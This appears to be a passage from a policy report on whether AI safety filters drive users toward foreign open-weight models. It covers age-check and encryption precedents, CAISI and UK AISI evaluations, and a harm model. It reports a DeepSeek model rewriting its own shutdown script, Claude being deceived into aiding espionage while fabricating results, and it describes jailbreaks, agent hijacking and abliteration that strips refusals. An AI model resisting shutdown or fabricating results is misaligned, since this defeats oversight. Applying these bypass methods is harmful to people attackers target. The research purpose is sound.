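These examples show that wanting local control doesn't automatically lead to choosing Chinese models. OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses Google's Gemma to summarize documents and Qwen, a Chinese model, for coding. The examples aren't a representative sample, so they can't show which country's models are most popular.

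It is also hard to find a case where a constraint on American models caused the choice. Singapore had full access to American models, and AI Singapore had built earlier versions of SEA-LION on Llama and Gemma. When it moved to Qwen, it replaced American open weights with Chinese ones, so no closed provider's filter was involved. Chinese hospitals lacked legal access to ChatGPT, but they also had a strong local product and China's data laws to consider. HSBC's agreement shows that a customer can run a model locally without the developer publishing its weights, if the developer agrees to license them.

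To estimate the effect of localization itself, researchers could compare similar hospitals or banks in two countries, one of which introduced such a law.

### Models withheld from Europe

Companies sometimes withhold models from the European Union because of its laws. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licenses for the Llama 3.2 image models and for all of Llama 4 deny rights to companies based in the EU, although Europeans may use finished products that contain the models. The Chinese developer Tencent also excludes the EU, along with the United Kingdom and South Korea, from its licenses for many of its Hunyuan models.

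A company with lawyers will probably respect Llama 4's license, even though anyone can find a copy of the model online. A German manufacturer that wanted to run Llama 4 could choose Qwen or Mistral instead. An American developer would then have lost a user, possibly to a Chinese developer, because of the legal uncertainty Meta complained about.

Public download counts don't show how often this happened, because they record who developed a model but not where it was downloaded. Llama also became less popular everywhere after Llama 4 disappointed many developers, so a decline in Europe would not by itself be good evidence that the license was the cause. Comparing the EU with Britain and Switzerland, where Meta's license permits Llama 4, would be more useful. If Qwen replaced Llama faster in France than in Britain, the license might be part of the reason.

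Hardly any German companies reported using Qwen or DeepSeek in Bitkom's summer survey, so any such effect there is probably small so far.

### Why chip controls test a different claim

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Chinese developers responded by turning to open AI software. The study counted forks on GitHub, which are personal copies of a project that developers usually make to modify it or contribute to it.

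The study covers the five weeks before and after each of four American policy decisions made between August 2022 and December 2024. After these decisions, the average AI project gained 0.143 more forks per week from developers the researchers associated with China, and 0.012 more from those they associated with the United States. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects.

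Jin and colleagues guessed developers' countries from the time of day, which is a serious weakness. They assigned every fork up to and including hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. If those hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group also includes the working day in India and most of Europe, and the morning in New York. The group covers 18 of the 24 hours, so if forks were spread evenly over the day and grew by the same percentage everywhere, its increase would be three times the American group's. The measured increase is about twelve times the American group's, so the longer period alone doesn't explain the difference, but a surge of interest in Europe or India could.

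Important AI models also came out in the same weeks. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released 13 days after the first decision, the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidized American chip production. DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the last decision. Either release could have led developers to copy AI projects even without a change in chip policy. Jin and colleagues report an association and don't claim that the controls caused the increase.

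Even a convincing effect would not show that safeguards drive users to Chinese models. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to build and run AI models, but they don't block access to Claude or ChatGPT, and most people in China had no legal access to either service before the controls. Forks also don't measure switching between models, because a Chinese developer who copies an American open-source project counts toward the increase. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers adopted American open models extensively.

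The controls could affect substitution indirectly, by changing which models exist. With fewer powerful chips, Chinese companies have more reason to develop models that need less computing power. Jin and colleagues found that, after the 2022 controls, Chinese research output grew relative to American output on topics such as compressing models and running them on small devices. Companies may also publish their models' weights so that outside developers can help improve them. If the chip controls contributed to better and cheaper open-weight models, they made it easier for users everywhere to leave an American provider. A safeguard introduced in 2026 could then drive away more users than the same safeguard would have in 2022.

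## Evidence from age checks and encryption controls

Governments have had similar disputes over age checks and encryption. Since 2023, 25 US states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and Britain introduced a similar duty in July 2025. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. These rules constrained the suppliers that obeyed them, but customers could turn to other suppliers, often foreign, that ignored the rules or were not covered by them.

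The evidence on age checks is much better than the evidence on encryption controls. American browsing records suggest that when adults spent less time on restricted sites, they moved about half of that time to unrestricted ones. Surveys of encryption products showed that foreign alternatives existed but didn't measure how many customers switched to them.

### Searches after the American laws

The first age-check law, Louisiana's, took effect on 1 January 2023 and requires sites to check ages if more than a third of their content is pornographic. The two largest sites responded differently. Pornhub, whose parent company is Canadian, introduced checks in Louisiana but blocked everyone, including adults, in nearly every other state that passed such a law. XVideos, whose owner is Czech, ignored the laws and stayed open.

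*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google searches to estimate how people reacted to the laws. Interest in a site changes for many reasons, so the study compared each state with a synthetic control, an estimate of what searches there would have been without the law. The basic method mixes states without a law, say 40 percent of one and 60 percent of another, so that the mixture's past searches closely match those of the state under study. The estimated effect is the gap between the state and the mixture after the law begins. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the study used a more flexible version, which estimates trends common to many states and how strongly each state follows them.

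After a first look at Louisiana, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and main method, which limited their freedom to pick a convenient result. Their preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), also reports 3,200 estimates based on other reasonable choices of dates, comparison states and methods, which supported the same conclusions.

| Search term | Change in the three months after a law took effect |
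|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN (virtual private network) | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

A court case delayed Texas's age-check law, and Pornhub stayed open there for several more months. Searches for Pornhub fell only after the site left, so people were probably reacting to the loss of access rather than to news about the law.

Ford, an economist at the US think tank Phoenix Center, found that VPN searches rose 47 percent in the week of the change and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

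### Why searches can't give a leakage rate

Dividing XVideos' gain by Pornhub's loss does not give a reliable diversion ratio, because Google scores each term against its own busiest week, which it sets at 100. Over three months, Pornhub lost 439.9 points and XVideos gained 362.1, so the ratio would be 82 percent if a point represented the same number of searches for both. But if Pornhub had two million searches in its busiest week and XVideos had one million, a point would represent 20,000 searches for Pornhub and 10,000 for XVideos, and the ratio would be 41 percent.

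Searches are also an imperfect measure of use. People who type a site's address don't search for it, although Lang and colleagues found that searches for both sites closely tracked visits. Someone may search for a VPN once and use it for months. Google infers location from a user's internet address, so when people use a VPN to appear in another state, their searches aren't counted in their own state's figures.

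Above all, searches don't show how many people gave up, which a leakage rate must account for. The small rise in searches for "porn" doesn't mean people watched more of it, because some were probably looking for a replacement site.

### What browsing records add

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids most of these problems by following about 555,000 individual computers and phones. It uses data from Comscore, which rewards people for letting it record their browsing and knows where they live even when they use a VPN. The study compares states where Pornhub had closed with states where it was still open.

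Before the closures, devices in the affected states spent an average of 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites. Almost half of that time went to sites that ignored the laws. The other 2.39 minutes went to sites that later closed or introduced checks. By the second month after the closures, those 2.39 minutes had split three ways:

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share |
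|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the restricted sites | 1.41 | 59% |
| Moved to sites without restrictions | 0.49 | 21% |
| Disappeared from these sites | 0.49 | 21% |

Brown and colleagues attribute the first row mainly to VPNs, though they couldn't observe VPN use directly.

Under the diversion formula, people who reach Pornhub through a VPN still count as using it. The restricted sites lost 0.98 minutes and the unrestricted ones gained 0.49, so the diversion ratio was 50 percent. But a regulator who wants to stop people from viewing pornography without an age check would also count VPN use as leakage. By that definition, leakage was 79 percent of the time spent on restricted sites.

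The difference matters for AI because a VPN hides a user's location but doesn't disable a filter that checks every request. A VPN can help people get around a national ban, as many Italians hoped when they lost ChatGPT, but not around Claude's biology classifier. Without VPNs, some of the Pornhub visitors who used them would have moved to XVideos and others would have given up. The leakage rate would have been between 21 percent, if they had all given up, and 79 percent, if they had all moved.

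These figures may not hold for everyone, because the panel includes only adults, 87 percent of its devices are desktop or laptop computers, and Comscore doesn't record private browsing. Time spent on XVideos rose by about a third, while searches for it rose 48 percent, so the search figure probably overstates the shift to the site.

### Britain's age checks

Britain's duty to check ages also applies to foreign sites, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine sites that don't comply. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), all ten of the most popular pornography sites now check ages, as do most of the top 100. Estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the duty took effect.

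In the American study, total time on adult sites fell by only 8 percent, but Ofcom's figure measures something different. Ofcom counts a person once for every site they visit in a day, so someone who visits one site instead of three lowers its total by two without giving up pornography. Its total also misses people who had connected to a VPN before they started browsing. Daily users of VPN apps rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million, though the data don't show why people used them. Ofcom also had no comparison country, so it couldn't rule out other causes.

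Some people moved to other sites. Of 17 sites without checks that Ofcom examined, ten gained visitors, and one grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. On average, though, traffic to sites without checks stayed broadly stable, while traffic to those with checks fell sharply. The BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* reports the company's own estimate, which is more than twice the fall for adult sites as a whole.

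Leakage may also grow over time. The number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen steadily since January 2026, as sites without them have become more popular. The American estimates cover only two or three months, so they would miss such a slow change. Ofcom can counter this shift by pursuing the sites that gain visitors. It has investigated 88 services so far, and 73 percent of them have added checks or blocked British users. A regulator can't do the same with copies of an AI model that people have already downloaded.

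The evidence is weaker for children, whom the rules are meant to protect. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8 percent visited a pornography site, and half of those visited only sites with age checks. But 47 percent of the sites the children visited had accessible pornography. Ofcom didn't compare these results with its previous study because its methods had changed, so the results can't show how many children switched sites.

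### Foreign encryption products and lost customers

In the 1990s, American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home but needed a license to export most of it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which monitors foreign communications, wanted to limit the spread of codes it couldn't break. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, by Altman and McGlone, points out that the controls didn't apply to products developed overseas. The rules also made no exception for software already available from foreign sources.

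Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the survey.

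This was good evidence that products were available, but not that customers bought them. Hoffman and colleagues found products through mailing lists, existing publications and web searches, and counted each one equally, regardless of how many people used it. The increase also doesn't show that the controls created foreign competitors, because the internet was growing quickly and the researchers expected that the number of American products had risen too.

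In a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Wolfe called the controls futile because strong encryption was readily available overseas. If the goal was to keep strong encryption from terrorists, a single good foreign product could defeat the controls even if no ordinary customer changed supplier. Stoica's argument about AI and malicious actors follows the same logic. Evidence of availability may be enough to support such arguments, but the claim that American companies lose business requires evidence about sales.

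The evidence on encryption controls was mixed. Hoffman and colleagues summarize a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets, but that customers sometimes chose foreign products because the American ones appeared weaker. Both agencies helped run the controls, so they had a stake in the findings.

The best example of lost business is Brokat, a German company that made software for internet banking. According to a 1998 report by a government advisory committee, it entered the market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Brokat won half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than 10 percent of its revenue, so American companies may have lost sales of other software too. But the report doesn't show how many of Brokat's customers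 would have bought American software without the controls.

The government relaxed the rules in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In 1996 it eased the limits on exports to financial institutions and on exports of products with "key recovery", which gives authorities a way to obtain the key. In 1998 it loosened the limits on medium-strength encryption and on stronger products for some buyers, such as insurance companies. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review.

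Companies had complained of lost sales, and businesses increasingly needed secure communications. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that widespread encryption was inevitable and, on balance, beneficial. The 1998 advisory report called the harm to American industry "palpable", but said export controls were only one factor in companies' success. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the 1999 count "arguably" contributed to the changes. None of these arguments depended on a measured leakage rate, so the decision to relax the controls isn't evidence that most customers had left.

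### How AI differs

| | Pornography sites | Encryption | AI models | Likely effect on AI leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | Small | Small on average | Open-weight models trail the best closed ones | Lower for ordinary work, higher for blocked requests |
| Switching cost | A click | Buying and installing a product | Low for individuals, often high for companies | Lower for companies |
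| Hardware | Nothing special | Often just an ordinary computer | Powerful servers for the largest models | Lower if users must run the model themselves |
| Uses affected | Everything on the site | Most encryption exports, with exceptions | A few kinds of request, or everything in a suspension | Less total use moves under a filter, but the rate may be higher |

XVideos offered much the same service as Pornhub, whereas open-weight AI models still trail the best closed ones. This quality gap should reduce leakage, because some users will tolerate a constraint to keep a better product. But users whose requests are blocked compare an open-weight model with a refusal or a weaker fallback, rather than with the closed model at its best. German banks similarly compared Brokat's product with the weaker encryption they could get from American companies. For blocked requests, the open-weight model may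 be the better option, which should increase leakage.

Leakage should also be lower among companies that have built software around one model, because switching is harder for them. It could be much higher among individuals who use a chatbot directly, since they can switch almost as easily as Pornhub visitors can change sites.

Running a large AI model privately is harder than opening another website or installing encryption software because it requires powerful hardware. This barrier is much lower for small models, since Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can run compressed models on consumer hardware. Hosting companies also offer the large models, so the hardware requirement does little to stop users from avoiding one provider's safeguard by going elsewhere. The requirement matters more if a government rule also covers hosts, since users would then have to run the model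 themselves or find a host abroad.

Pornhub's closures affected all its visitors in a state, while Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's launch filters affected only a small share of sessions, so the filters should move less use in total. But a larger share of the affected use may move. About half of the time people stopped spending on the restricted pornography sites didn't go to other popular adult sites, whereas a company investigating a break-in can't simply give up. The leakage rate for that kind of work could therefore be well above 50 percent.

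Exceptions can reduce leakage among such users. Encryption products designed only for cash machines or for checking passwords faced looser export rules, much as verified biologists can now use Claude with looser filters. The 1998 advisory report said business customers treated encryption as "a checklist item" and wouldn't buy software without it, so a company without an exception could lose the whole sale over one missing feature. AI users who pay by the token can more easily keep their usual model and send only the blocked request elsewhere.

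## Whether displaced use becomes more dangerous

When a safety constraint pushes users to another model, it adds danger only if the new model is riskier than the old one or if the people who switch are the ones likely to do harm. In government tests, Chinese open-weight models helped with many harmful requests that leading American closed models refused. The agencies that ran these tests also found the Chinese models weaker at hacking, so an attacker who switches may do less damage than with an unrestricted American model. There is much less evidence about how many attackers switch.

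### Official tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models for the US government, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models. In January 2025, the original R1 had failed to block any of 50 jailbreak prompts used by researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, according to Fortune (2025).

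CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. This weakness affects users who mean no harm, such as a company that moves its email assistant from Claude to DeepSeek to save money.

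Political censorship also mostly affects ordinary users. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later and found that its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English.

CAISI has a political role in this debate. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's next major safety evaluation was more favorable to a Chinese developer, which makes a simple bias against Chinese models less likely.

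### The 2026 tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

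However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, but an attacker wouldn't need to state one. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent this kind of work either.

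The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

These comparisons depend on how the testers set up the models. CAISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and the Claude models as publicly offered, with the companies' filters on, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and added no filter. The results therefore fit a user who leaves Claude to run GLM privately, but they could overstate the danger for a user who moves to a hosted service with its own filters. For example, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a test by the safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown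 script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them.

A model can comply with a request without giving useful help. CAISI's biology test recorded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct.

### Chinese and American open-weight models compared

Most of these tests set Chinese open-weight models against American closed ones, so they can't separate the effect of nationality from that of openness. A better comparison comes from Reflection AI, an American company that tested its own open-weight model, Beam, alongside 12 others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes two kinds of test. In the first, people wrote harmful requests, about half of them in conversations designed to get around refusals, and the model passed if it refused or steered toward something safe. In the second,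 a simulated malicious user pressed an agent to carry out a harmful task. Ten of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Developer's country | Refused or redirected: biological weapons | Refused or redirected: hacking | Agent complied with harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | United States | 83% | 89% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | United States | 78% | 81% | 47% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 67% | 83% | 44% |
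| Inkling | United States | 64% | 80% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 66% | 65% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 63% | 67% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | China | 61% | 80% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 60% | 77% | 4% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 57% | 72% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 24% | 37% | 53% |

In conversation, the Chinese models generally refused less, but most had refusal rates within seven percentage points of Inkling's on biological weapons. As agents, all of them except DeepSeek V4 Flash complied less often than the models from OpenAI, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab. The agent test left out weapons and hacking, so it provides little evidence about the most dangerous uses. DeepSeek's refusals on hacking roughly doubled between V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash.

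Reflection benefits if Beam scores well, and it trained Beam with a scoring rule similar to the one in the conversation test. But it had no such reason to favor DeepSeek over OpenAI.

Three models, including Beam and GPT-OSS-120B, refused 61 to 77 percent of a separate set of 398 high-risk biology requests. The other ten, including Nvidia's and Thinking Machines Lab's models, refused at most 36 percent. In Weidener and colleagues' protein-design test, refusals also depended more on the developer than on the country. A biologist or an attacker who leaves Claude for an American open-weight model may therefore find safeguards about as weak as a Chinese model's.

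### Why developers can't enforce safeguards on released weights

Refusal training is the only one of a closed provider's protections that is part of the model's weights. Filters, monitoring and account bans depend on requests passing through the provider, so they don't apply to a downloaded model.

Users can undo the refusal training too. They can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen examples. Gomes cites a UK AISI finding that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. Users can also edit the weights directly to suppress refusals, a method known as abliteration. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, reports that a pilot test of terrorist misuse found almost no guardrails on models altered this way. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

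All of this applies equally to American developers. OpenAI can't repair a copy of GPT-OSS on someone else's computer any more than Z.ai can repair a copy of GLM-5.2.

Gomes objects that closed models share part of the problem. Researchers also removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can screen what customers submit for fine-tuning, and it can shut down an altered model because the model never leaves its computers.

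An open-weight developer's last effective control is the decision to publish the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepSeek announced on 3 December that a model approved for its hosted service would need a separate approval before the company released the weights.

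Outsiders can rarely check what such reviews find. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis surveyed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, nine of which had results at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

### A break-even calculation

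Suppose that each use of a domestic model causes an average of 1 unit of harm without a safeguard and 0.2 with it. On a foreign model, the same use causes 1.5 units, because the model refuses less and nobody monitors it. These numbers are only illustrative. If the people who switch to the foreign model account for a share *m* of the original harm, then:

**Harm with the safeguard = 0.2 × (1 − m) + 1.5 × m**

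Without the safeguard, total harm is 1. If users leave at random, *m* is the share of users who leave, and the safeguard reduces total harm unless more than about 62 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.3) leave. But if a few users cause all the harm and all of them leave, total harm rises by half.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the foreign model is much less capable and causes only 0.6 units of harm per use, even without safeguards.

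| Who switches to the foreign model | Share of original harm (*m*) | Total harm if the foreign model causes 1.5 | Total harm if the foreign model causes 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A random 10% of users | 10% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| A random 62% of users | 62% | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 1% of users, who cause most of the harm | 80% | 1.24 | 0.52 |
| The few users who cause all the harm | 100% | 1.50 | 0.60 |

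A safeguard can increase total harm only if the foreign model is more harmful than the domestic model would be without the safeguard. In the last column, the foreign model isn't more harmful, so the safeguard reduces total harm even if every attacker switches models.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who leaves switches to the foreign model. If users left at random and half of them gave up instead, harm would fall even if nobody stayed, because half the original use at 1.5 units of harm comes to 0.75.

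Random departures are very unlikely to reach 62 percent, since the earlier rough estimates for Fable 5's filters implied that fewer than one session in a hundred would move to open-weight models. The danger is in the bottom two rows, because departures probably aren't random. A filter on hacking requests mainly drives away attackers and security staff. Security staff don't add to attacks when they leave, so the result depends on the share of departing users who are attackers, which could be large or small.

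### Which models attackers use

The best-documented attacker with a choice of models used an American one, Anthropic's Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organizations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* says the group convinced Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, then delegated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to it. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also invented some results, so the operators had to check its work by hand.

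This group could have run DeepSeek or Qwen on its own computers, where no American company would have seen it. It chose Claude even though Anthropic doesn't serve China, most likely because Claude was better at the work and its safeguards were weak enough to fool. Some dangerous users evidently stay with a closed model, where the provider has a chance of catching them. But the best open-weight models were further behind closed models in 2025 than they are now, so the same group might choose differently today.

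Other attackers have used open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen, hosted on Hugging Face, for commands to run on a victim's computer. The team tentatively linked the malware to APT28, a Russian military hacking group, and Google's threat researchers later confirmed that attackers had used it in live operations. Writing short commands doesn't require a leading model. There is no indication in the reports that an American model had refused the hackers first, so the case is evidence that open-weight models are misused, but not that safeguards pushed the hackers to use one.

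Some malicious users combine models. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media. The tool appeared to run on Meta's Llama. An operator like this already has an American model to use when OpenAI closes the account.

Bans don't always drive people to another provider. In October 2025 OpenAI again banned accounts linked to Stop News, a Russian influence operation it had disrupted the year before. The operators had returned to ChatGPT and were using it to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

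These cases can't show what share of attackers use each kind of model, because companies mostly report misuse of their own services. Anthropic could describe the spying campaign only because the group used Claude. If the group had run Qwen privately, investigators might have found the break-ins without learning that an AI model was involved. An increase in reports about Claude could also mean that Anthropic has become better at detecting misuse.

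Companies could measure part of what happens after a ban. Anthropic and OpenAI could share payment details or internet addresses from banned accounts with hosts such as OpenRouter, which could check how many reappear within a month and which models they use. They would need a comparison group of similar unbanned accounts, because many attackers use several models anyway. They would still miss anyone who ran a model on their own hardware.

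### How much the capability gap limits harm

An attacker who has to use a weaker model may achieve less. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the agencies switched off the American models' filters to measure their full capabilities, so the results are a reasonable guide to how much capability attackers would lose if safeguards completely blocked them from using American models and they moved to a Chinese one.

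| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that gave full control of the target program, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed about 60 percent as many steps as the American models, which is the source of the 0.6 in the break-even table. But the number of steps completed is a poor measure of harm, because an attacker who gets halfway through a network may steal nothing or may already have found the customer database.

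Kimi K3 finished the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. If each Kimi K3 attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as a single attempt with the strongest closed models. But the simulation had no defenders, and the attacker started with access to the network. On a real network, repeated failures would probably alert the defenders.

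Repeated attempts are also cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long run of the same network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, though it did not get as far in the test.

The capability gap between models matters most for difficult attacks. A scammer who wants a convincing email doesn't need the best model, so he loses almost nothing by moving to an open-weight one. Such uses could well do more harm on the foreign model than on an unfiltered domestic one, because the domestic provider can no longer spot the pattern of abuse and close the account.

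There is little direct evidence for biology. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. Eight of the ten people using Kimi and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one participant earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points. The trial can't establish Reflection's conclusion that neither model materially helps novices, because it had no group working without AI and was too small to rule out a rare success.

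The capability gap also closes over time. UK AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Estimates depend on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI (2026), which included tests that aren't public, put it about eight months behind.

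A safeguard that sends attackers to an open-weight model may delay them by only a few months. That delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix software with the help of stronger closed models. UK AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Z.ai has reported that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 outperformed Claude Mythos 5, a newer model than those above, on a major cybersecurity benchmark in August, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes the response of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The same article says Kimi K3's failure to gain full control in any of the 41 tasks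 suggests the alarm may be exaggerated. But Kimi K3 is a different model, released a month earlier, so its result is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3.

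## What the evidence implies for safety rules

Safeguards seem to push very little ordinary AI use to foreign models, so fear of substitution is a weak reason to remove safeguards. The measurements are less reassuring about people whose requests a filter blocks, and rule designers need to consider where those people will go. Governments have also begun to restrict Chinese models directly. They can remove an app from stores or keep a product out of public offices, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

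### Whether restrictions backfire

Gomes makes the most detailed case that restrictions backfire unless they come with a monitored alternative. But Gomes expects people who want to evade oversight to leave even when such an alternative exists, and so prefers to let anyone download weights and have mechanisms built into the chips check how people use those weights.

Gomes gives no leakage rate for any of these policies and accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. Gomes claims only that displacement may cancel part of the benefit, which is consistent with keeping a safeguard whose leakage is small.

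The technology industry made a related argument in its open letter of 24 July 2026. The letter launched with 25 signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By the next day it had 32, including OpenAI (Xinhua, 2026, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*). The letter argues that open weights increase competition and reduce dependence on a single provider, that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a few closed models could become single points of failure. Hugging Face's blocked requests support the point about defenders, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 supports the one about single points of failure.

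Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, summarizes the letter as a warning that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese AI. Those restrictions are limits on releasing open weights, which are very different from the filters on Claude. Closed providers don't offer weights that users can download and adapt, so if the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights, people who need them would have few options besides Chinese models. Something similar could happen to what followed Llama's decline, which left Chinese models with most open-weight use. The letter's warning is therefore convincing for a ban on American open weights, but it is little evidence of how many people a filter drives away. Many of the signatories also benefit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them.

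### Whether safeguards are still worth having

Defenders of safeguards can argue that few users leave, or that those who do leave get a weaker model. The usage data support the first argument for ordinary work, and investors' reactions to a major Chinese release provide some independent evidence. Taboga compared prices before and after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026:

| Developer | Price change, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
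|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | −17.1% |
| OpenAI | −5.0% |
| Anthropic | −1.8% |

Investors seem to have expected Kimi K3 to take business mainly from other Chinese developers. Taboga attributes this to the switching costs described earlier and to the large American developers' capacity to serve many customers. The evidence is rough. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed, so their figures come from futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. Chip stocks were also falling that week, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

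The second argument depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, objects to judging risk by the lag alone and argues that policymakers should also look at what Chinese systems can do.

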